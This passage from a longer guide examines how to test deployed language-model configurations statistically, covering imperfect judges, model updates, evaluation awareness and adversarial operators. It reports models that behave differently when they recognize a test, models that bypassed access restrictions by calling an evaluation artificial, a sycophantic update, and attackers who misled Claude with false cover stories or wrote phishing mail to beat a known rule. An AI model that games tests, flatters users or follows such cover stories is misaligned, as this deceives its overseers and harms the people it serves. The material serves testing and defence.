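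Sensitivity and specificity can also change from one set of responses to another. One of the two AIRBench researchers scored 200 responses by hand and agreed with the judge on 80 per cent. The published figures imply that the judge wrongly flagged 17 of the 104 acceptable responses, a specificity of 84 per cent. Yet it flagged only 0.63 per cent of Gemma's responses overall, and correcting that rate with the sensitivity and specificity from the 200 responses gives an impossible failure rate of minus 26 per cent. The 200 responses presumably included far more borderline cases than the rest. False alarms can also inflate the counts of hidden failures, because one false flag in 150 runs marks a prompt as failing. If the judge wrongly flagged one response in a thousand, independently each time, 14 per cent of prompts that never failed would be marked as failing. For Qwen, 16 per cent of the previously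 clean prompts were marked as failing.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval to the corrected estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such estimates can degrade sharply as judges get worse. Their variance grows with 1/(Se + Sp − 1)², where Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so halving Se + Sp − 1 quadruples the variance. Comparisons can also mislead if the judge is more accurate on one configuration's answers than on another's. For example, if the judge tends to miss refund promises in very short replies, the instruction "Keep answers short" will look safer than it is.

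When failures are rare, the airline can deal with false alarms by having people read every conversation the judge flags, which is about 39 out of 3,887 at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Missed failures are harder to correct because they are among thousands of conversations the judge didn't flag. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge of transaction agents already in use recognized only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and concludes that a reported rate of zero can't bound the true rate without independent human data. If the tester knows the judge's sensitivity, Se, the clean-run formula becomes n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − Se × p). With a judge that catches one refund promise in five, excluding a failure rate of 1 per cent takes 1,497 clean runs instead of 299.

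### Forecasting failures beyond the sample

Even if a configuration makes no refund promises in 2,995 test runs, it could still make nearly 1,000 in a year of a million conversations. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million runs with no refund promises.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* tries to avoid this cost by measuring each query's own failure rate, which it calls the elicitation probability, instead of waiting for failures to occur. It converts each probability p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). The straight line that it fits to the ten highest scores is

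ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

In one of the paper's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different jobs and personalities, then answered multiple-choice questions under them, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Forecasts are most useful when no sampled prompt has made the misaligned answer more likely than not, but in those cases the errors were larger, at 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the simpler method.

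On requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast of the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model seem safer than it is.

The researchers could read most of these probabilities directly from the model because they looked at fixed answers or phrases. For free-form answers, they had to sample at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* suggests that its method for estimating small probabilities could make these inputs more accurate. The forecasts assume that the sampled queries and the later ones come from the same population, and the researchers did not test people who adapt their queries to the model.

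A covering array doesn't supply such a sample. Its 13 rows are too few for a meaningful "ten highest", and the tester picked them to cover combinations, not to represent the prompts that operators write. The airline could still apply the method to customer requests by fixing one system prompt, drawing a thousand past requests at random, estimating the failure rate of each, and forecasting the highest failure rate among the next 100,000 requests.

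### Flaky tests

Software testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code. Common causes are a slow network, tests that depend on the order they run in, and two processes that finish in a varying order. Many teams automatically rerun a failed test and accept a pass on the second or third attempt.

Much of their practice suits language models. A tester should record the full text, seed and model version of every failing run, and rule out ordinary causes such as a tool timeout. Repeatable generation helps here, and Gond and colleagues list integration testing and isolating subtle bugs among its uses. But if the tester removes one sentence from the prompt and the replay passes, that doesn't show the sentence caused the failure, because the replay is only one new draw from a different prompt.

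Retrying a test until it passes does not suit language models, because the variation is usually the product's own behaviour. Retrying makes sense when the product works and the fault is in the test or its surroundings. A configuration that wrongly promises refunds in 10 per cent of conversations will pass at least one of three attempts 99.9 per cent of the time, but a customer who has one conversation still has a 10 per cent chance of being wrongly promised a refund.

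Confirming a repair is also harder. If a bug makes a test fail every time, a programmer who fixes it needs to see the test pass only once. But suppose the airline sees one refund promise in 299 runs. Its best estimate of the failure rate is 0.33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.01 to 1.9 per cent. If it then rewrites the prompt, it needs 895 runs without a refund promise to show with 95 per cent confidence that the new rate is below one in 299.

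## Does a result still hold after an update or outside the test?

Suppose the airline rewrites its prompt, and the model then completes 895 runs without promising a refund. That result applies to the model that was tested. If the provider replaces the model a week later, the airline has a new configuration even though it changed nothing itself.

With ordinary software, a tester can usually pin a version, so the product keeps using release 4.2 of a database until somebody decides to move to 4.3. The tester can then see which lines changed and rerun the tests that use them. An operator who rents a language model can often pin a version too, but this keeps constant only part of what produces the answers.

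### What can an operator pin?

Most operators reach a model through an API, the interface their program uses to send requests to the provider's servers. Rules differ between providers, so the table gives only the usual ones.

| What can change | Can an API customer fix it? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Usually, by requesting a dated snapshot |
| The operator's system prompt and reasoning setting | Yes, by sending them with each request |
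| Hidden system text in the provider's own products | No |
| The provider's safety filters | Mostly no |
| Routing of requests to servers | Mostly no |
| Serving software and hardware | No |
| Retirement date of a snapshot | No |

A name such as "gpt-5-chat-latest" points to whichever version the provider currently chooses, while a snapshot keeps the same weights until the provider retires it. According to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, in 2023 OpenAI kept its snapshots available for only a few months. Customers can sometimes hold part of the routing constant. For example, OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) announced in November 2026 that API customers could have GPT-6 Luna run in India, Japan or Australia. An operator who downloads an open model can hold everything in the table constant, but has to run the servers.

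One model name can also refer to two versions at once. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a new version released in August for ordinary chats, while the Work and Codex products kept the old one.

### When the weights change

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions, and both models made more formatting mistakes when writing code.

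*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disputes many readers' conclusion that GPT-4 had become less capable. The first version of the study had asked whether 500 numbers were prime, and all of them were. When the critics added 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In signal detection terms, the response bias had changed while discriminability stayed close to zero. The figures of 84 and 51 per cent come from a later version of the study and may be compatible with the criticism, because the critics had excluded composite numbers with factors below 30, which are easier to recognize. The first version had also counted code as a failure if surrounding text stopped it from running directly, without checking whether the code itself was correct. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou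 himself said it was difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse. Whether capability or only behaviour changed matters less to an operator, since a prompt that relied on the old behaviour can stop working either way.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes to the training, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they might have made the model sycophantic. The prepared evaluations and a small user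 trial had produced good results. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy, and rerunning a test suite can't reveal a failure it doesn't measure.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger change under a single API name, gpt-5-chat-latest. A simulated user drifted into delusions or conspiracy theories over 20 turns, and another model graded the replies. In mid-August 2025, negative behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, outweighed positive ones, such as pushing back, by about ten to one. In early October, with the same 14 opening prompts, positive behaviours outweighed negative ones by a similar factor. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were so few conversations. A plausible cause of the reversal is an update on 3 October that, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5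 System Card* (2025), improved how ChatGPT's default model responds to people in distress.

An update to ChatGPT made its answers shorter but less accurate. OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to free users on 7 October 2026 and replaced it with a new version under the same name on 29 October. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that answers to health questions became 12 per cent shorter. Rates of factual error rose on all six of OpenAI's measures, though they stayed below those of the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The score on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health questions, fell from 27.2 to 22.8. The score on a mental health benchmark fell from 51.7 to 48.7, with a standard error of about one point for the new version. If the old score was equally uncertain and the two errors were independent, the fall is about 2.2 times its own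 standard error, so it could be due to chance but probably isn't.

### When the weights stay the same

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software that served its Claude models in August and September 2025. The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests on 5 August. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed the load, the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers the same model, it peaked at 0.18 per cent. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so a tester working in one long conversation could have missed the fault or met it repeatedly.

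The second fault occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so that Thai characters could appear in an English answer. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates the serving code for the chips, and could drop the most probable token from consideration. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had masked this fault, in the ordinary software sense, until engineers removed the workaround in August. The company's evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

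In spring 2026, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released code that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug made this happen on every later turn, until a fix on 10 April.
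- On 16 April, it added limits on the length of answers to the system prompt, and removed them on 20 April.

None of the three changes affected the API, so an operator who sent its own prompt and settings directly to the same models would have avoided them. An idle session was enough to trigger the reasoning bug, yet the bug passed code reviews and automated tests. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning had suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The length limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a drop of 3 per cent. Anthropic says that the length limits harmed code quality in combination with other prompt changes.

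Outsiders may not be able to tell which layer has changed. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 the same questions in its chat interface every day for about a month. They also asked for its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August 2026. On those days its comments averaged 82.5 words instead of 71, and it rated hypothetical reforms lower, while its scores for presidential actions barely changed. Models are unreliable about their own cutoffs, but the changes in its other answers on the same days suggest that a different model or configuration was running under the same name.

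### Which tests should an operator rerun?

Software testers often save time with test selection. They record which lines of code each test runs, and after a known change they rerun only the tests that run the changed lines. If an airline corrects its refund calculation and only 12 of 400 tests use that code, it can rerun just those 12.

When the provider retrains a dense language model, this rule selects all 400 tests, because retraining can change every weight and every answer depends on all of them. The rule also fails after an edit to the system prompt, because the model processes the whole prompt before each answer. The length limits in Claude Code seemed to concern only style.

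Rerunning only the tests related to an update's subject is no safer. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to write insecure code also changed its answers to unrelated questions. For example, the model asserted that AI should enslave humanity. An operator who reran only the programming tests after such an update would have missed these changes.

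The tester therefore has to rerun the whole suite after an update or leave some behaviour untested. For the airline's 13-row array, ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent took 3,887 conversations, and GPT-6 Luna changed after 22 days. Rerunning a random part of the suite takes fewer conversations and can estimate the average effect of an update, but it can miss a change that affects only a few kinds of request.

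Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) studied this problem in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, using prompts that classify toxic comments. They argue that regression testing, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work, needs fundamental changes for language models because correctness means something different, small changes in prompts matter, and answers vary between runs. An update can also change which prompt works best, as one would expect from the evidence that instructions affect models differently.

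*GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (2025) proposes using the regression tests as data for automatically adapting a prompt to a new model. This could save a lot of manual work, but a prompt adapted to pass a set of tests will tend to pass them, so the operator needs fresh tests to judge the result.

### Has the model changed, or only the answers?

Some results differ between two runs of the same model. Kaplan notes that when Chen, Zaharia and Zou repeated questions to unchanged models, the answers disagreed 2.8 per cent of the time for one model and 7.0 per cent for another. At those rates, a suite of 500 tests would show 14 to 35 changed answers without any update.

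The direction of the changes helps to separate an update's effect from this variation. Suppose that 30 of the airline's tests passed before the update and fail after it, while 10 did the reverse. If the update had no effect and the tests are independent, each of these 40 changes is equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about 0.2 per cent of the time. The number of changes also helps, because an update that breaks 40 tests and repairs 40 others leaves the pass rate unchanged but produces 80 changes, far more than the 14 to 35 expected.

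To know how many changes to expect when the model stays the same, the tester needs to compare two samples from the same model, which Kaplan calls a null test. An operator should run this test before the old version is retired. Paraphrases of one question tend to fail together, so Kaplan counts each question and its six paraphrases as one independent unit.

Kaplan tried the method on two small open models after training them on medical advice that was partly harmful. One set of 180 prompts tested whether a model sought more resources than its task needed, and another used requests from HarmBench. Training on the harmful advice shifted behaviour on both sets much more than training on correct advice did. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score didn't change because the shift was concentrated in a few of them.

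Turning reasoning on also hid the change. When Qwen3.5 9B reasoned before answering, its behaviour was indistinguishable from that of a model trained on correct advice until at least three quarters of the training data was harmful, and the change became visible only at 90 per cent. With reasoning off, the same weights produced steadily worse behaviour as the harmful share grew. An array with a column for reasoning on or off could have caught this if the tester had rerun it after the training. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately and in small models, so the experiment doesn't show how often a provider's update has such an effect.

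### Is the tested system the one people use?

Even without an update, the tested configuration may differ from the one people use. OpenAI runs its benchmark of difficult conversations on the model without system-level safeguards, to check the model's own behaviour. The error rates therefore don't describe the complete product, and OpenAI warns that they don't represent average traffic either.

Kirgis and colleagues compared ChatGPT's chat interface with the API versions that OpenAI provides for evaluating its behaviour. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and went the other way. Testers therefore can't assume that API results are always better or always worse than results in the product.

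### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use. If this ability affects the model's behaviour, a test result may not apply in ordinary use, even when the configuration is identical.

There is good evidence that models can distinguish evaluation from deployment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Laine and colleagues found in 2025 that frontier models, when asked, classified transcripts as evaluation or deployment well above chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted a simple classifier to the activations of six models. In every model, at the best layer, it ranked a random evaluation prompt above a random deployment prompt more than 70 per cent of the time (chance is 50 per cent). But a classifier may pick up any difference between the two sets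 of prompts, and information in the activations may not affect what the model does.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing statements about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar edits in open reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. Both findings may be correct, since the teams studied different models and measured different things. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models often behave more safely when they mention being tested, but this is a correlation, and the danger may also be obvious in prompts that look like tests. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it, so counting such statements can miss cases.

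Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. This shows that such a correction can work when researchers already know how the model behaves outside the test, but the method requires access to the model's internals, which an operator renting a model doesn't have.

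Recognizing a test can also make a model's score worse. According to 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), OpenAI tested whether its models would bypass access restrictions. GPT-6 Sol did so in 28 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Luna in 15.9 per cent, both less often than the GPT-5.6 versions. OpenAI noted that the models increasingly recognized evaluations and often justified forbidden actions by saying the environment was artificial. Most commonly, they mistook the evaluation for a prompt injection test and treated a genuine restriction as an attacker's instruction. The rate in ordinary use could therefore be lower than the measured one.

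Suppose a configuration fails with probability p in ordinary use, but in a test the model recognizes a share r of the requests as tests and never fails on those. The test then shows a failure rate of (1 − r)p, so 1 − r replaces the judge's sensitivity in the earlier formula for clean runs. With p at 1 per cent and r at 90 per cent, the tester needs 2,995 clean runs instead of 299. If r is 100 per cent, no number of runs is enough. The tester usually doesn't know r, and the calculation assumes that the model is no more likely to recognize requests on which it would fail than other requests. If it is more likely to recognize them, 2,995 clean runs are too few.

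Being in a test is like a setting that has the same value in every row of a covering array. If it masks a failure, the array can cover every combination of the other settings and still miss it. Adding realistic requests may help, but no test can include a row that is run outside a test. Kaplan found no less drift on the most test-like prompts than on the others, which is reassuring for those results but doesn't rule out an effect. Kaplan also cites a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

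### A car that recognized its emissions test

Ordinary programs rarely behave differently when they are being tested, but the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the software detected official emissions tests from signals such as steering position, speed and air pressure. It ran the full emission controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

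A covering array of speeds, loads and temperatures would have missed the difference between Volkswagen's test and road emissions if the tester had run every row under conditions that the software identified as the official test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by measuring exhaust while driving on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers had programmed the software to behave differently during the test, so investigators could find the code and the company could remove it. A language model can acquire similar behaviour in training without anybody intending it, and the operator then has no such code to look for.

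An operator can still measure the product in use, as the researchers did with the cars. The airline could have people read a random sample of real conversations every week, which would also reveal some of the unannounced updates and serving faults. Customers' privacy may limit this, as it did when Anthropic's engineers investigated the faults of 2025. The readers would also find a refund promise only after a customer had received it.

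## What changes when an operator is looking for a configuration that fails?

The eighth assumption behind covering arrays was that whoever chooses the configurations is not looking for one that fails. An airline that reads a sample of its own conversations wants to find refund promises and stop them, but some operators prefer the bad output, or don't mind it if it makes money. When the assumption is false, the same test results support much weaker conclusions.

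Let q(c) be the probability that an operator chooses configuration c, and f(c) the failure rate of that configuration. The risk from operators who choose for ordinary reasons is an average:

Σ q(c) f(c), summed over all configurations c.

Evidence that this average is low gives average-case assurance. Worst-case assurance is a limit on the largest f(c) that anybody can reach. If somebody finds and uses the worst configuration, all of q falls on it, and the average equals the maximum.

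The strength-16 array in the twenty-sentence example left only 0.13 per cent of the prompts untested, so an operator who picks a prompt at random will rarely choose an untested one. But every failing prompt was among the untested ones, and an operator who kept each wording that made a promise more likely would soon reach them.

### One configuration in a million

A lock with six dials of ten digits has a million combinations, one of which opens it. If a thousand people each try one combination at random, the chance that any of them opens it is about 0.1 per cent. One person working through the combinations in any order needs about 500,000 tries on average. But if each dial clicks at the right digit, that person can set the dials one at a time, checking at most 60 positions.

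A language model often gives some feedback of this kind. A prompt that hasn't yet produced a refund promise may produce apologies that come close to one, or the failure rate may rise from 10 to 20 per cent when one sentence changes. The feedback is noisy, and by the earlier formula for comparing two rates, telling 10 from 20 per cent takes about 200 runs of each version. At 200 runs for each of the 60 positions, the search takes 12,000 conversations. If the rates are 1 and 2 per cent, it takes about 138,000. Some failures give no feedback. If a model behaves normally until one exact password appears in the prompt, near misses produce the same behaviour as any other prompt, and the search again needs 500,000 tries. The figure of one in a million is therefore a poor guide to how long a search will take.

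A few operators searching for failing configurations can also find more of them than all other operators create by accident. Suppose one operator in a thousand searches, and one search in ten succeeds. Then one operator in 10,000 has a failing configuration because of a search, which is a hundred times the accidental rate of one in a million.

### Who is searching, and for what?

| Person | What they choose | What they want |
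|---|---|---|
| Careless operator | A system prompt, without much thought about risk | A product that works |
| Commercially motivated operator | The best of several prompts | More sales or lower costs |
| Malicious operator | A system prompt, and a false story if the model needs one | The harmful output |
| Outsider | Only the input, such as an email | To get past a configuration they know or can guess |

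The careless operator comes closest to the accidental case, but doesn't choose prompts at random. People write similar prompts for similar jobs, and a prompt that someone would naturally write can be very bad. GPT-4o mini let through 97 per cent of phishing emails when given a permissive executive-assistant prompt that a busy developer might write on the first day. A tester worried about this operator should sample prompts that operators really write.

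A commercially motivated operator may search for a failing configuration without meaning to. Suppose the airline tries 50 prompts and keeps the one under which the fewest customers pursue a refund. If one prompt in a hundred misleads customers about their rights, and those prompts deter the most refund claims, there is a 39 per cent chance that the 50 include at least one. The airline would then pick a misleading prompt, even if nobody there knew why it worked. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 arose in a somewhat similar way, since its training had rewarded answers that users liked.

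A malicious operator considers the product to be working when it harms users. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) assumes such an operator in its threat model, one who writes the system prompt so that a friendly chatbot asks users for personal details during the conversation. The chatbot is following its instructions, and the operator has no reason to report the result as a fault.

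In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The criminal had kept preferred methods in a file of standing instructions that the tool reads. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign that used Claude against about thirty targets, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was running defensive tests. Both accounts come from the company that sells the model and cover only activity it detected, so they don't show how often such attempts fail or go unnoticed.

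The second case also points to a limit on any test of configurations. A real security company could truthfully give the model the same explanation, word for word. Whether the model should help would then depend on who wrote it, and a covering array has no column for that.

### An outsider who knows the rule

The leaked prompts that Patsakis and colleagues collected suggest that an operator shouldn't count on keeping a configuration secret. Litvak measured how much knowing the configuration could help an attacker. Instructed to check whether the sender's domain matches the domain in the link, GPT-4o mini blocked 93.7 per cent of the phishing emails, but 30.1 per cent (22 of 73) of the emails built to satisfy that rule.

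The first figure includes the 73 emails, so the fall is larger than it looks. GPT-4o mini blocked 98.7 per cent of the other 927. The lower figure is uncertain because it is based on only 73 emails, but its 95 per cent confidence interval, about 21 to 41 per cent, is still far below 98.7.

One might suspect that the 73 emails were simply harder to recognize. The averages over all 11 models suggest the opposite:

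| Phishing emails blocked (%) | Minimal prompt | Domain rule |
|---|---|---|
| The other 927 emails | 54.9 | 84.6 |
| The 73 emails that satisfy the rule | 81.2 | 43.1 |

With a minimal prompt, the models caught phishing emails that took the domain rule into account more often than ordinary phishing. The rule raised the detection rate on ordinary phishing but nearly halved it on the emails that took the rule into account. An operator who compared the prompts only on ordinary phishing would have chosen the domain rule.

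The effect varied widely by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 6.8 per cent of the 73 emails, while Qwen3 235B caught 94.5 per cent, with no significant drop. Litvak attributes Qwen's result to its continued use of other signs, although the prompt told it to rely mainly on the domains. An automated search found supporting language in 98 per cent of the longer replies that approved one of the 73 emails, but its search terms included phrases as general as "no red flags". The narrower category of replies citing consistent domains covers 65 per cent.

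Litvak built the emails with the rule in mind but didn't revise them in response to the models' answers, and no real attacker took part. An attacker who could revise them might do better. But a real mail system has information the models didn't see, such as whether the recipient has ever written to the sender.

Allowing the models to block emails that looked suspicious for other reasons raised GPT-4o mini's recall on the 73 emails to 76.7 per cent. Litvak then reran ten emails that had still got past three models, and nine, nine and seven of them got through again. This is weaker evidence of a ceiling on what prompts can achieve than Litvak suggests, because the ten were chosen because they had already got through, and the models ran at temperature 0. The explanation for the ceiling is more persuasive. The text of an email doesn't show who registered a domain or when, so the model has to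 look that up, however well the operator words the prompt.

### What does an unsuccessful search show?

Companies often employ a red team, people who try to make a system fail before real attackers do. If the red team finds nothing, how reassuring that is depends on how good the search was. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an observed rate of harm belongs to the model and the search procedure together. Let q₁ be the probability that one attempt succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After n independent attempts that all fail, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by

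[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

Suppose each prompt in a fixed list of 520 has a 0.1 per cent chance of drawing harm from an unsafe model and a 0.05 per cent chance of drawing it from an acceptable one. If no prompt draws harm, the odds that the model is unsafe fall only slightly, to 0.77 times their earlier value. If a skilled search succeeds 90 per cent of the time against unsafe models and 10 per cent of the time against acceptable ones, one failed attempt divides the odds by nine. But if a search succeeds 90 per cent of the time against both kinds, a failure leaves the odds unchanged. Red teams usually report only their success rate, which doesn't distinguish these two searches.

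Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula. To estimate them for a real search, a tester would have to run the search on systems already known to be safe or unsafe, and few such systems exist. The formula does show why enlarging a fixed test helps little with rare failures. For example, 100,000 runs without a failure multiply the odds that the failure rate is one in a million, rather than half that, by only 0.95. One reproduced failure is enough to show that a model can produce some output, but a test that finds no failures is barely evidence that it can't.

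Defenders can search too, and usually have more resources. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, explains why this may not be enough. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, so the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only 1 per cent. (Anderson's text gives 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, which is ten times what the assumptions imply.)

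The calculation treats all bugs as equally hard to find. If some are much easier to find than others, both sides will tend to find those first, so the defender will know more of the bugs the attacker finds. Configurations of a language model probably also differ a lot in how easy they are to find, which is a reason for providers to try the obvious ones. Anderson also mentions two better solutions. A single fix may remove a large class of bugs, and designers can make the security-critical part so small that testers can find all its bugs.

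### Where coverage works against an adversary

Combinatorial testing has long been used in security. *Combinatorial Security Testing* (Simos, Leithner and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of one research programme. The clearest success against a deliberate opponent is in hardware.

A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit hidden in a chip. It activates when a particular pattern appears on a few of the chip's input bits, and can then, for example, make the chip decrypt when it should encrypt. The buyer doesn't know which bits the attacker chose. In *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos tested covering arrays on a simulated encryption module, treating 128 input bits as the factors.

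| Bits in the trigger | Possible triggers | Tests that cover all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32,512 | 11 |
| 4 | 170,688,000 | 112 |
| 6 | 347,111,116,800 | 720 |
| 8 | 366,003,879,014,400 | 17,544 |

The arrays activated every Trojan whose trigger was no longer than the array's strength. Random tests did about as well on the Trojans tried. For one eight-bit trigger, the array set off the Trojan 67 times, and an equally large set of random tests did so 71 times. But 720 random tests missed 4,268,479 of the six-bit patterns, or about one in 80,000. That is too few to matter if the trigger is chosen by chance, but an attacker who knows the tests can choose one of the missing patterns. The covering array prevents this because it includes every six-bit pattern. The buyer could instead draw new random tests after receiving the chip, so that the attacker couldn't plan around them, though there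 would be a small chance of missing the trigger.

This worst-case assurance depends on the chip module having a fixed number of input bits and giving the same output each time, and on a trusted version of the same algorithm to supply the correct answers. The attacker also has a reason to keep the trigger small, because extra circuitry is easier to detect by other means. *Combinatorial Methods Enable the Detection and Location of Hardware Trojan Horses* (Simos, Kampel and Kitsos, 2022) therefore recommends covering arrays up to a certain trigger length and established hardware tests beyond it. Without those other tests, the attacker could use a 20-bit trigger, which 17,544 random tests would have less than a 2 per cent chance of containing. In *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits*, Kampel, Kitsos and Simos (2022) went on to locate triggers of up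 to eight bits as well as detect them.

Many attacks on software exploit ordinary mistakes, so the interaction rule helps in security testing too. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods in Cybersecurity Testing*, a single parameter appears to cause more than 90 per cent of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the memory reserved for its data. The estimate comes from more than 3,000 vulnerability reports.

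Before an array can cover free text, testers have to define the parts the text is built from. To test websites for SQL injection, researchers whose work NIST lists wrote three attack grammars, which are sets of building blocks with rules for combining them, and used the array to cover combinations of blocks. As with the FIND command, this works because a formal definition specifies what the program accepts, but system prompts have no such definition.

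Testers can also apply covering arrays directly to security settings. *Better Safe Than Sorry! Automated Identification of Functionality-Breaking Security-Configuration Rules* (2023) treats each rule in a security guide as on or off to find rules that stop a system from working. The paper had no data on how many security rules a failure typically involves, so it relied on the figures for ordinary software. Its method also requires a new array whenever somebody adds a rule, and a hostile operator of a language model can add a sentence at any time.

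### What can make the search harder?

A provider can restrict what operators write. If operators can only switch ten approved sentences on or off, there are 1,024 possible prompts, and the provider can test them all before a malicious operator searches them. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent or more for every prompt takes the 306,176 conversations calculated earlier, which cost about $31,000 at ten cents each. This comes close to assurance about the worst prompt an operator could choose, but only for requests like those in the test. Fixed templates are inconvenient for operators who need thousands of words of their own instructions, and adding even one free-text box, such as "Describe your company", creates too many possible prompts to test them all.

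Rate limits make the search slower. Someone searching blindly with a limit of 1,000 trials has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a one-in-a-million configuration. The same limit doesn't hinder a search with clear feedback that takes 60 trials, while the noisy search of 12,000 conversations would need twelve accounts. Identity checks make those extra accounts harder to get, so the two measures work better together. Identity checks also help with false stories, since a provider can ask a customer to prove it is a security company. But they do little about the commercially motivated operator, who has a real company and name. An airline with a million conversations a year also needs a high rate limit, and a dishonest business of that size could spread its trials among ordinary traffic. Neither measure applies to an open model that the operator runs on its own computers.

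Monitoring works best against long searches. If the provider notices each suspicious trial with a probability of 1 per cent, independently of the others, a searcher has a 55 per cent chance of completing 60 trials unnoticed, but practically no chance of completing 12,000. The randomness of the output, which makes honest operators run so many tests, helps the provider here by forcing the searcher to repeat trials. The provider still has to tell trials from normal use. A monitor that wrongly flags one conversation in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms a year from the airline alone.

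In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects to the idea that a defender's job is only to leave no holes for attackers to find. Separating privileges, making stolen data less valuable and responding quickly to a break-in are all worthwhile, although none of them removes a hole. The same is true of a provider's decision to close an account after some harm has occurred. In the extortion case that Anthropic reported, closing the account came too late for the 17 organisations, but it could still protect later targets.

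The remaining measure is to set limits that the operator can't lift. Withdrawing the refund tool while the assistant reads email protects the airline from its customers, but the airline can switch the tool back on, so this doesn't protect customers from the airline. A limit binds the airline only if somebody else controls it, such as the provider or a bank. Anderson's small critical part would here be a rule at the bank that refuses any payment above €500 without a signature. No wording of the system prompt can change that rule, and the bank can test it with a few amounts on either side of €500.

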